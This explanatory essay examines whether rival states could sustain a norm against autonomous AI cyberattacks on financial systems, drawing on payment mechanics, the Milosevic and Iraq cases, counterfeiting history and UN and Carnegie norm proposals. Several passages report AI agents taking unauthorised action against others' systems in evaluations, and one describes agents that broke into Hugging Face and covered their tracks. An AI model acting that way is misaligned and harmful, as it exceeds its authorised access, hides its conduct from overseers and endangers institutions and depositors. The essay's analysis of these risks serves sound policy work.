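# Can a norm against autonomous AI attacks on financial systems hold up under rivalry?

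## What is a norm against AI attacks on financial systems?

A norm against AI attacks on financial systems would be a shared expectation among states that none of them will use AI agents to corrupt or shut down the institutions that hold and move money. It would build on states' existing voluntary rules against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and payments whose failure would seriously harm a society. The idea of a special rule for finance predates today's AI. Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017), in *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, asked the G20 group of large economies to treat manipulating such data as off limits in peace and in war. Since then, software has become able to carry out an intrusion with little human direction, which makes it harder to tell who decided on it.

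In a hypothetical case, an AI agent inside a clearing bank, which settles payments for other banks, raises Bank A's balance by $30 million one morning. It lowers Bank B's by the same amount, so the totals still agree. That afternoon, engineers discover the change and find evidence pointing to servers in a rival country. The rival government denies involvement and suspects a false flag, an operation designed to put the blame on someone else. Neither government knows whether the other ordered the attack. Possibly nobody did, and an agent sent to read the ledger may have changed it while pursuing another goal.

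### Norm, treaty and policy

A norm is conduct that states expect of each other, whether or not a legal text backs the expectation. It falls between a treaty and a unilateral policy. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, so a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the others. A unilateral policy is one government's decision about its own conduct. The next government can drop it overnight and, in cyber matters, may never tell anyone. Maurer and colleagues recount that the United States reportedly held back from cyberattacks on Saddam Hussein's financial systems. That restraint is only a policy on its own, but it becomes part of a norm if other governments come to expect the same restraint and would call an attack wrong.

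A norm holds when most parties comply, when they treat a breach as a breach, and when the rule survives it. People tend to forget the second condition. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule and then claims an exception confirms the rule. A false denial can also confirm a rule to some extent, because a government that denies hacking a bank partly concedes that it shouldn't have. But denial also protects the attacker, and if every attack on a bank ended in a denial that nobody challenged, the norm would have failed well before anyone renounced it. An absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that the norm holds, since it may only mean that nobody had a reason to attack or that nobody noticed the attacks.

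As of early December 2026, no group of states is known to have adopted a norm specifically against AI attacks on financial systems, and the nearest agreements of the past few months deal with other things. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, reported that the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The American summary did announce a regular dialogue and an incident channel, an agreed line for reporting and asking about dangerous events. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither comes with enforcement or verification, a way of checking compliance that the other side can trust. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

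The two presidents went a little further in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both sides want a human involved before any major military operation. That rule requires a human decision but doesn't limit the targets. An officer who personally approved corrupting a bank's ledger would comply with it. A quiet intrusion into a bank also probably wouldn't count as a "major military operation".

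Other governments have mostly prepared for attacks. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. The declaration covers model evaluation, accountability and early warning, and includes no promise by states not to attack each other's banks. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the G7's finance ministers have approved exercises that simulate AI attacks on banks. When the G20's finance ministers met in North Carolina at the end of August, they discussed AI as a source of growth and an aid to cyber resilience, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026).

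Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the European Union to press for red lines on autonomous operations against civilian infrastructure. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article drawn from a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges a blanket ban on the AI agents that run such operations unlikely to succeed and urges states to affirm that their existing infrastructure norms apply to these agents. Even without that affirmation, a rule against damaging a payment system seems to cover the damage whatever tool causes it. But this reading of the rule doesn't help much when an accused government says that the tool acted by itself.

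### Following one payment

A single payment shows what such a norm would protect. A builder in Leeds owes a supplier in Cardiff £200,000 and pays through CHAPS, the British system for large same-day payments. She approves the payment in her bank's app, and the bank deducts the sum from her balance. The bank then sends a message over Swift, a cooperative whose network carries standardised payment instructions, but not money, among more than 11,000 institutions. The money moves at the Bank of England, where both banks hold accounts. In a step called settlement, the central bank lowers one bank's balance by £200,000 and raises the other's by the same amount. Finally, the supplier's bank credits the supplier.

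Banks in different countries often have no central bank at which they both hold accounts, so they pay each other through commercial banks that hold accounts for them. This is one reason a large clearing bank is an attractive target.

Each stage of the payment changes a record. A cyberattack can damage a record's confidentiality (whether it stays secret), its integrity (whether it stays correct) or its availability (whether people can reach it when they need it).

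| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank | An intruder copies account details and payment histories | The payee's account number or the customer's balance changes | Customers cannot log in or pay |
| Messaging network | An intruder reads who is paying whom | A forged or altered instruction looks genuine | Instructions do not arrive |
| Central-bank settlement | An intruder sees which banks are short of cash | Banks' balances with the central bank are wrong | Payments queue, and banks waiting for incoming money cannot pay others |

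Governments would give up some of these attacks more readily than others. Reading payment traffic is ordinary espionage, and few intelligence services would promise to stop. But the access that lets an intruder read a ledger is often much of the access needed to change it. So a defender who finds a foreign agent inside a settlement system can't easily tell whether it is there to spy or to sabotage the system later.

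### Why a false record is worse than a missing one

Settlement finality is the legal rule that a completed payment cannot be undone. It exists because banks pass money on within minutes. If a bank collapsed at four in the afternoon and its liquidator could reclaim everything it had paid out since midnight, as the insolvency law of some countries once allowed, every bank that had already spent money received from it that day would face a shortfall. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 removed that danger for the payment systems it covers. Someone who receives money by mistake may still owe it back, but they repay it with a new payment rather than by reversing the original.

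The rule that protects banks from each other's failures makes it harder to recover from a corruption attack. Suppose the clearing bank's rules make each payment final once it credits the receiver. The agent changes Bank A's recorded balance from $50 million to $80 million and Bank B's from $90 million to $60 million. At ten o'clock Bank A pays $70 million to Bank C, and at eleven Bank C pays $60 million of that to Bank D. At noon Bank B tries to pay $75 million, which its true balance would cover, but the system rejects the payment. Rumors spread that Bank B is short of cash.

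At three o'clock the engineers find the false entries. They have two options, neither of which would undo the rumour about Bank B. They could restore the copy of the ledger from nine that morning, but this would erase the payments to Bank C and Bank D, which are final. Or they could let the payments stand and correct only the false entries. Bank A's account would then be $20 million below zero, because it really had $50 million and paid out $70 million. The clearing bank would have made a $20 million loan that nobody decided to make, and it would take the loss if Bank A could not repay it.

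This example is mild because it involves a single change, discovered the same day. An agent that altered thousands of balances by small amounts over three weeks would also leave false figures in the backups, and each bank's records would no longer match those of other banks. After an outage, by contrast, engineers generally know when the records were last correct, so they restart the system and work through the queue.

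Maurer and colleagues base their case for an integrity rule on this difference. They name settlement finality as one of the hurdles to recovery and write that experts widely agree that integrity is the most worrying risk. They were arguing for a proposal and give no measurements, and the ranking surely depends on size, because a week without central-bank settlement would do more harm than one false balance that the overnight checks catch. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, warned in an August letter that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told institutions to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. A norm that covers only integrity would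 leave out much of that danger.

### How much of the attack does the machine decide?

An autonomous offensive agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a cyber operation over many steps without a human approving each one. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how such an agent works in a loop, in which the model makes a plan, picks a tool, uses it, looks at the result and decides what to do next. A computer worm can also spread through thousands of machines unattended, but it does not qualify because it repeats one script.

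The degree of human involvement in an AI attack varies. The AI may only advise, suggesting a weak point or drafting code, while a person carries out every consequential step. Under supervised execution, the AI acts by itself within limits set by a person, who watches and can stop it. With the least involvement, a person sets a goal once, such as "get into that bank's ledger", and learns the outcome later, if at all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, draws the critical line between a system that waits for approval of each action and one that acts within authorised limits, subject to a person's veto. The definition above follows that line, so it covers both supervised execution and attacks in which a person only sets the goal.

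Some engineers would define autonomy more strictly. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) grades security tools from Level 0, no tools at all, to Level 5, full autonomy, and says a system does not qualify for Level 5 if a human can veto its actions at any point. He worries that customers will trust an "autonomous" product too much and stop checking its work, and a strict definition is sensible for that purpose. In a norm between rivals, it would create a loophole, because a military could seat one officer at a screen with a stop button and call the operation supervised while the agent took thousands of actions that the officer never read.

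In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty targets and had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people still made the critical decisions. The campaign therefore counts as an autonomous attack under the broader definition but not under the strict one.

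Even the broader definition squeezes several things onto one scale. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model of how AI agents could undermine civilian control, separates five:

- how long the task runs
- how many kinds of action the agent can take
- how open its surroundings are
- how much authority it has
- whether it can create further agents

An agent with a narrow task that can copy itself may be harder to stop than one with a broad task that cannot. Agents also differ in skill. Just Security uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" only for systems that can do what now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. A norm for finance would also have to cover much weaker agents, because they could still alter an account balance.

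### Who is behind the attack

The false entries at the clearing bank could have come from a state's military or intelligence service, a criminal gang after money, or a proxy, which is a group that acts for a state or with its tolerance but doesn't formally belong to it. A norm applies to states, so it covers gangs and proxies only if states also promise to restrain them.

The remaining possibility is an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Martin reports that during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes one breach in which nearly 700 OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then covered their tracks.

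Csernatoni and Pawlak hold that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, even when an agent picks its own targets or escalates, though they expect proof to be much harder. The practical response should still depend on whether a government chose to attack or an agent is out of control. A threat of retaliation may deter a government that is weighing an attack, but it won't stop an agent that is already out of control. In that case, the victim mostly needs the operator to admit ownership and shut the agent down. At first, however, the victim may see only the false balances, which look the same in every case.

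### Three tests for the norm

The norm has to pass three tests. The first is specification, which requires that states can write the rule so that both sides would recognise a breach. The second is monitoring, which requires that someone can find out who is complying. Monitoring includes attribution, the work of establishing and publicly stating who is responsible for an operation. The third is durability, which requires that states keep complying once they suspect cheating, blame the wrong party or see an advantage in breaking the rule.

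A rule can pass one test and fail another. "No government will use an AI agent to change a balance at a foreign bank" is clear enough, but it would not have settled the dispute at the clearing bank, which was about who had acted. Two states might monitor each other almost perfectly and still abandon the rule in the first week of a war. They might also keep it for decades while seeing very little of each other's conduct, because each would lose too much if the other's banks failed.

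## Why would rival states spare each other's banks?

Rival states would spare each other's banks mainly out of self-interest. A government that breaks a rival's banks may leave its own exporters unpaid and its own banks short of cash, and it can foresee this without signing any agreement. In a brief for the G20, Maurer and colleagues argued that sabotage of an electricity grid mostly hurts one country and its neighbours, while false data at a large bank could bankrupt it and spread losses around the world. A year later, Maurer (2018), in *The Case for Pragmatism and an Opportunity for Sino-U.S. Leadership*, suggested that the United States and China share enough of this interest to cooperate on finance even when wider talks are going badly.

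### How the damage would come back

Suppose China sends an AI agent to corrupt the ledger of a large New York bank during a crisis. The bank no longer knows what its customers own, so it stops making payments. Some of the Chinese banks with branches in New York would be waiting for that money, and Chinese exporters would be waiting for their American customers to pay. China also holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in dollar assets, which would be hard to sell while dollar payments were stuck.

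Fear could spread further than the missing payments, because customers of other banks cannot inspect the ledgers and do not know whether the same agent is inside their own bank. They may withdraw money from banks that are sound. The attack could also harm China more directly. If the agent got in through a flaw in software that Chinese banks use too, the Americans, or criminals who copied the method, could use the same flaw against China. China would also have little ground to object to retaliation in kind.

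A government that expects to win a war has another reason to spare its enemy's banks, because it will need working money in the defeated country. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials flew in dollar bills, partly from Iraqi assets that Washington had seized, to pay civil servants and pensioners. That worked in a largely cash economy, but it would be much harder where wages and pensions exist only as ledger entries. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports that 92 percent of 25 central banks surveyed had limited offline payment options or none. But a war between nuclear powers is unlikely to end in occupation, so this reason probably matters less to Washington and Beijing than the prospect of trading again afterwards.

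### When one large bank stops paying

The best estimates of how far a single attack would spread come from Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They call their paper, *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a "pre-mortem", a study of a disaster before it happens. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the American system for large payments between banks, which carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day. The five most active banks sent close to half of it.

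For each day of the year, the economists deleted every payment that one of those five banks had sent and kept every payment it had received, because a bank whose computers are down can still receive payments over Fedwire but can't send them. They then recalculated how much each of the other banks would have held in its account at the central bank that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. For example, a bank that usually ended the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would be impaired below $8 billion.

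On average, only 6 percent of banks were impaired, but they included some of the largest, because big banks mostly pay each other.

| Scenario | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One of the five banks sends nothing for a day | Impaired banks hold 38% of all bank assets, leaving out the attacked bank |
| The attacker picks the worst day of the year | About 63% more damage than on an average day |
| Other banks react by hoarding cash | Unsent payments can exceed 2.5 days of US economic output |
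| The bank stays down for five days | Impaired banks hold nearly 60% of assets, and the cash shortfall grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |
| A technology provider that serves several large and medium-sized banks fails | Impaired banks hold 60% of assets, counting the provider's own clients |

In the journal version, Eisenbach and colleagues (2022) lowered the first figure to 31 percent. An impaired bank in this model is short of cash but may be nowhere near bankruptcy. The simulation also leaves out the Federal Reserve, which would surely lend heavily and relax its rules within hours. But lending can't correct a false ledger. Even if the central bank covered the $122 billion shortfall, the attacked bank would still not know which customers should get the money.

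The model's biggest limitation for the self-interest argument is that it doesn't estimate losses outside the United States, such as in Shanghai or Frankfurt. Two of its results do suggest international links. The economists looked for the smallest group of lesser banks whose failure would impair one of the big five. Using only American banks with under $10 billion in assets, they found such a group on 23 of 250 days. When they added the American branches of foreign banks, they found one on 180 days. These branches have few assets but move a lot of money to and from the largest American banks, so a shortage at those banks could presumably spread to the branches too. The economists also considered a failure of CLS, the system through which banks settle trades between currencies. If banks had to make those payments over Fedwire instead, they would need to send, on average, about twice the reserves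 they held.

No real attack has tested any of this. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote in 2024 that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). The OECD, a research body run mainly by rich countries, offers indirect evidence from markets, finding that the premium lenders charge for credit risk could rise more than fivefold in a stressed market and that it peaks when the stress coincides with cyber activity against banks. Much of that rise must come from the stress, so the same attack in a calm week would probably raise the premium less.

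Attacking a rival's banks is riskier when the attacker's own banks use the same technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new kinds of attack than about scale. Banks everywhere rely on the same cloud services and operating systems, so an AI that finds one flaw can use it against many banks at once. But sharing can also attract attackers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model many institutions that depend on one AI system. As the number of users grows, an attacker can do more damage, while breaking in may be no harder. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the logic seems right. An attacker that also depends on a shared system has a reason to spare it, but for other attackers sharing makes the system a better target.

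### Milosevic's accounts and Saddam's banks

*Cyberwar and Sabotage* (Vistica, 1999) reported that in May 1999, two months into NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, President Clinton secretly authorised the CIA to go after President Slobodan Milosevic's money. Government hackers were to break into foreign banks, and officials believed they had found his accounts in Russia, Greece, Cyprus and elsewhere. Some intelligence officials objected that the operation would violate the sovereignty of friendly countries and invite attacks on American banks, and that the United States would lose most if people stopped trusting the world's banks. *Alleged CIA Cyberwarfare on Foreign Banks*, an industry protest by the Financial Information Protection Association, added that such an attack would set a bad precedent.

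Officials were making the self-interest argument well before anyone proposed a norm, but it is less clear whether that argument decided anything. Defence officials gave several reasons for leaving the accounts alone, according to *Military Grappling With Guidelines For Cyber Warfare* (Graham, 1999). One was legal, as the Pentagon's lawyers had warned that misuse of cyberattacks could lead to war-crimes charges and had told commanders to be wary of targeting banks. The officials also said that the arsenal was untested and that Yugoslav systems were too rudimentary or scattered to attack by computer. No plan for a cyber attack on Yugoslav networks reached a formal legal assessment, so it is unlikely that a legal ruling stopped one.

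Specialists quoted in *computer security who won the balkans cyberwar* (2002) thought the government could have reached the money, but lack of time may also have mattered, since the order came only a few weeks before the war ended. The evidence also has a gap, because Graham's sources worked in defence and the order went to the CIA. The files described in the Clinton Library's *Cyber warfare and Kosovo* are unlikely to settle the matter, as they are press transcripts, briefings and guidance. The 1999 case is therefore weak evidence of deliberate restraint.

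Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners prepared a cyberattack to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's accounts and cripple his government's financial system. Markoff and Shanker (2009), in *U.S. Weighs Risks of Civilian Harm in Cyberwarfare*, quote a former Pentagon official who said, "We knew we could pull it off". The Bush administration never approved the attack because officials feared it would cause financial havoc across the Middle East and Europe, and perhaps in the United States. *Cyber War Against Iraq*, a less reliable account, cites unnamed Pentagon sources who said that Iraq's banks were linked to a financial network in France, so the attack might have shut down cash machines in Europe.

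In the same war, the administration did approve an attack on Iraq's communications. It knocked out some telephone service in neighbouring countries, and officials accepted that damage. The size of the possible blowback explains the different decisions better than a general respect for civilian infrastructure does, since civilians used the phone networks as well as the banks. Military usefulness probably played a part too, because cutting an army's communications helps on the first night of an invasion, while unpaid wages take weeks to matter.

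Richard Clarke, who had just left his post as the president's cybersecurity adviser, worried about setting a precedent. Graham (2003), in *Bush Orders Guidelines for Cyber-Warfare*, quotes him asking, "Do you want to legitimize that kind of weaponry?" But Clarke was talking about cyberattacks in general, and nothing public connects his worry to the decision on Iraq's banks. Around the time of the invasion, Steve Durst, co-founder of a security software company, told eWeek he doubted that anyone would spare America because it had held back.

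Both cases also concern the United States, which would suffer more than any other country if people lost trust in banks, so they are weak evidence of what Russia or China would do.

### Forged banknotes

Counterfeiting is an older test case, because a forged banknote is also a false financial record. In 1925 Dutch police caught Hungarian nationalists trying to pass forged French francs, and the plot was traced to senior Hungarian officials, including the chief of the national police. France took the matter to the League of Nations, which led to the Geneva convention of 1929. States that joined agreed to punish the forging of foreign money as severely as the forging of their own and to help each other catch forgers. Almost every state benefited from this agreement, since any country's notes could be forged abroad.

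The convention treated forgers as criminals and had no clause on what a government might do to an enemy's currency in wartime. Germany, which had joined it, soon forged British money on an enormous scale. German planners first considered dropping fake notes over Britain to destroy confidence in the pound. In the later version, Operation Bernhard, the SS forced Jewish prisoners in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp to produce notes with a face value of about £134 million. The SS mostly spent the notes, including on agents and supplies. The Bank of England stopped issuing notes above £5 in 1943, and the pound survived.

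Germany was already at war with Britain and had little trade with it left to lose, so it had mostly lost the interest that motivated the convention. But once the SS began spending its forged notes, it needed people to trust real pounds, because the forgeries would otherwise be worthless. A state that steals from banks similarly needs the stolen money to keep its value, which gives it a reason to avoid wrecking the whole system but no reason to leave individual banks alone.

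The comparison makes the ledger norm look stronger than it is in one respect. Forging on this scale took years, a workshop of more than a hundred prisoners and a network of people to pass the notes. An AI agent that already has the right access to a ledger could do comparable damage in minutes.

### States with less to lose

Maurer and colleagues concede that a few states are "relatively detached from the global economy" and might attack anyway. North Korea, which pays for weapons partly by stealing from banks and exchanges, is the obvious example. They expect the states that accept the norm to unite against such a violator. That may work against a small, isolated country, but it is less likely to work against Russia, which is large and which the states that would have to enforce the norm have pushed partly out of Western finance.

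After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut several large Russian banks off from Swift. That March, Vladimir Putin said everyone now knew that financial reserves could simply be stolen. Russia's *Foreign Policy Concept* (2023) lists among its aims limiting the power of unfriendly states to abuse their dominant position in the world economy. Both statements present finance as a weapon the West already uses, though neither threatens to corrupt Western ledgers.

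China's foreign ministry made a similar complaint in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), which called American financial dominance a geopolitical weapon and objected to unilateral sanctions. Some Chinese officers had considered using finance offensively long before that. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* attributes to Chinese doctrine the view that financial war is "just as terribly destructive as bloody war". The phrase closely matches one in *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), a book by two Chinese air force colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui. One of their scenarios combines a secret attack on a country's financial markets with computer viruses planted in advance. The book was never official doctrine, so it is evidence that the idea circulated among Chinese officers, but weak evidence of present policy.

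An American negotiator could answer that sanctions differ from ledger attacks. Sanctions are public, and the government that imposed them can lift them. A corrupted ledger harms depositors who have no part in the dispute, and may be impossible to restore. A norm could ban ledger attacks and leave sanctions alone. But that bargain would be lopsided, because the United States would keep a powerful financial weapon while a country under sanctions would give up one of its few ways to hit back.

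Sanctions don't entirely remove Russia's interest in sparing the Western financial system. Much of the frozen Russian money was held at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps records of who owns securities. Russia's claim to the money depends on those records, so it presumably wants them to stay accurate. That reason lasts only as long as Russia hopes to get the money back.

Separate payment systems weaken restraint only slowly. China opened its own system for cross-border payments in renminbi in 2015, and Russia began building a substitute for Swift's messaging network after the first sanctions over Ukraine in 2014. Such systems cut some of the technical routes by which trouble at an American bank could reach a Chinese one, but they wouldn't protect a factory in Guangdong whose American customer couldn't pay its bills because its bank was down. As long as the two countries trade heavily,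 disabling American banks would also hurt China, whichever network carries China's own payments.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, told a Bank of England conference in November that efforts to destabilise the financial system are increasingly likely (Popowicz, 2026, *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*).

### Perhaps the attacks were just too hard

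A sceptic can explain the whole record without any norm, by arguing that attacks on banks were difficult and brought little benefit. In the 1999 case, Vistica's sources said that agents would have had to visit each bank, open accounts and study how it worked before hackers could try to get in. In Iraq, the benefit was doubtful. Shortly before the invasion, Saddam's son Qusay had about a billion dollars in cash trucked out of the central bank, and an attack on a ledger would not have affected that money.

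The Pentagon official's confidence about the 2003 plan counts against this explanation, although people who build a weapon tend to believe it would have worked. The contrast with the phone networks is better evidence, because officials accepted a small amount of damage abroad but refused to risk a large amount. That still falls short of a norm. The United States had no general objection to destroying an enemy's money, and in January 2016 it bombed a building in Mosul where Islamic State kept cash that had no connection to anyone else's bank.

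Which explanation is right matters more now than it did in 2003, because if the difficulty of attacking banks was what protected them, that protection is disappearing. Adrian and colleagues write that cyberattacks used to be limited by the expertise, time and coordination they required, and they judge that AI is reducing all three limits. The European Central Bank likewise warned in November that AI is making attacks on banks cheaper and faster, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

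Fear of blowback could still restrain governments even if AI made banks easier to attack, and an agent that chooses its own route through a network gives a cautious government more to worry about. But AI could also make that fear seem unnecessary. In simulations by Eisenbach and colleagues, an attack on the same bank impaired roughly three times as many other banks on the worst days as on the best ones. An agent that had spent months reading payment traffic could help an attacker choose one of the milder days, or a bank with few foreign connections. Bush's officials held back because they could not rule out havoc abroad. Their successors might approve an attack if an AI forecast that the damage would be contained, even though they could not confirm the forecast beforehand.

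## What have states promised about critical and financial infrastructure, and did they keep their word?

States agreed in 2015 not to damage each other's critical infrastructure. Within six months one of them had apparently broken that promise, and others have since prepared to break it. No group of states has adopted a separate promise about financial data, although several people have drafted one. The pledge with the best record, against commercial spying, seems to have held for only two or three years.

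### An American recommendation on bank balances

Richard Clarke, who had worried in 2003 about legitimising cyberattacks, was an early advocate of a rule for finance. In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, he and Robert Knake proposed a ban on altering the data or damaging the networks of financial institutions at any time. The ban would have covered logic bombs, hidden code that does its damage later. In a 2013 report quoted in Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability*, Clarke's company suggested that governments start with separate declarations, and said that arms control often begins with promises not to do things that no one intended to do.

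That year Clarke also sat on the President's Review Group, five experts whom President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. In recommendation 31 of their December report, they urged the United States to support a norm that governments would not use cyberattacks to "change the amounts held in financial accounts or otherwise manipulate the financial systems". They argued that people can rely on financial statements only if they don't have to keep re-checking the balances, and that an attack might set off escalating counterattacks. They said American policy already ruled out such attacks, and they wanted Washington to write that commitment into trade agreements.

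The same recommendation asked governments not to steal industrial secrets for their own companies. Obama acted on that part a month later, when he barred American agencies from spying to give American firms an advantage, and he went on to press China for a similar promise. He made no comparable effort to stop governments from altering bank balances, probably because Chinese hackers were stealing American companies' designs but no rival was known to be altering American financial records.

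### The UN norm and the Ukrainian grid

In June 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state conduct online. Under norm 13(f), named after its paragraph in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that break their obligations under international law and deliberately damage critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public. Under norm 13(h), states should answer appropriate requests for help from a victim and act on requests to stop attacks coming from their own territory. The United States had pressed for both norms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. The G20's leaders endorsed the experts' work that November.

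The reference to international law weakens norm 13(f) considerably. The experts wrote that their norms don't restrict anything that international law allows, so an accused government can reply that its operation was lawful. The norm also doesn't define "critical infrastructure" or mention finance, although Estonia had asked the group in 2014 to pay particular attention to the financial system.

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had broken in months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen passwords for remote access and studied the control software. During the attack, they opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations while operators watched their own cursors move across the screen. They also wiped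 computers and flooded a call centre with fake calls so customers couldn't report the outage. Crews restored power within about six hours by switching the equipment back on by hand at the substations.

This was almost exactly the conduct that 13(f) describes. Ukraine quickly blamed Russia, which denied involvement, but other governments were slow to react. American officials published technical findings without naming a culprit. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv in December 2016. The European Union and the United States took more than four years to treat the first blackout as a breach. In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on the Russian military intelligence unit it held responsible, and that October American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers.

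Russian forces were fighting in eastern Ukraine, but Russia denied that too, so it couldn't easily argue that a peacetime norm didn't apply.

### The pledge on commercial spying

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, such as Chinese hackers' recent theft of more than 21 million people's personal records from the US government's personnel office.

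Xi made the promise under pressure. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions over cyberattacks, and in late August American newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit within weeks, and he sent his security chief ahead to negotiate.

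Detected intrusions then fell sharply. FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. In June 2016 it reported that their known break-ins had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, which fits the criminal charges better than the promise. The timing also fits changes inside China, where Xi was fighting corruption and taking control of the army, and officers who hacked companies for private profit had become a liability. The decline may also have been smaller than it looked, because the work was moving from army units to the civilian Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch, and FireEye could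 count only the break-ins it detected. Its count also included ordinary espionage, which the pledge allowed. Most plausibly, the threat of sanctions and Xi's own reforms both helped reduce the hacking, and the pledge gave him a respectable way to promise what he was already partly doing.

By 2018 American officials were saying that China had resumed the commercial spying it had promised to stop. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computers, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Several American allies made the same accusation, which China called a fabrication. A breach was hard to prove because the pledge covered only theft intended to give companies a commercial advantage,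 and a stolen jet engine design can help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer.

### Carnegie's rule for financial data

The G20 came closest to a financial norm in March 2017, when its finance ministers and central bank governors warned in their Baden-Baden *Communiqué* (2017) that malicious use of technology could "undermine security and confidence and endanger financial stability". They promised to make their financial institutions more resilient and asked the Financial Stability Board to review existing rules by October, but they made no promises about their own governments' hackers.

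Nine days later, Maurer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a draft commitment to fill that gap. Under its central ban, a state must not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms", whether the data are stored or in transit. Including algorithms matters because an attacker who alters the formula a bank uses to price its bonds can falsify its accounts without changing a balance. Maurer and colleagues explained that secretly installing code capable of corrupting financial data would also be a breach, even if nobody ever triggered it, though the draft rule itself doesn't state this.

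Besides obeying the ban, a state must respond promptly when another state asks it to stop such manipulation from its territory or by its citizens. In the hypothetical clearing bank attack, the victim's government could ask the rival to shut down the servers that the evidence pointed to. It wouldn't first have to prove who gave the order, and the rival would need to explain a refusal. But the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by law", which leaves room for excuses, and a government that ran the attack could destroy the evidence while shutting down the servers.

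Financial firms would also have to follow existing security standards, such as the guidance that regulators of payment systems and securities markets issued in 2016. Otherwise a bank might rely on the promise and spend less on its own defences.

Maurer and colleagues wanted the ban to protect every financial institution. The banks that regulators class as globally important are based in only about a dozen countries, and other governments would have had little reason to support a rule that protected only those banks. The ban would bind only states, because Maurer and colleagues thought persuading governments would be hard enough without trying to persuade terrorists and criminals too.

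### Why it left out outages and included war

The authors limited the rule to data integrity partly because false data are harder to repair than an interruption. They noted that the most common attacks on availability, which flood a website with traffic, are temporary and that defences exist. They also had a political reason for leaving availability out. Governments sometimes use sanctions to cut a bank's owners and customers off from their money, which is somewhat like an attack on availability, so a broader ban might have drawn sanctions into the negotiation. They suggested that the Financial Stability Board later study whether to protect the availability of certain critical systems. They left out confidentiality because intelligence agencies would keep reading bank data regardless of the rule.

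Leaving out availability made the draft easier to sign, but it also meant the draft didn't cover the kind of failure the New York Fed economists simulated, in which a large bank stops sending payments.

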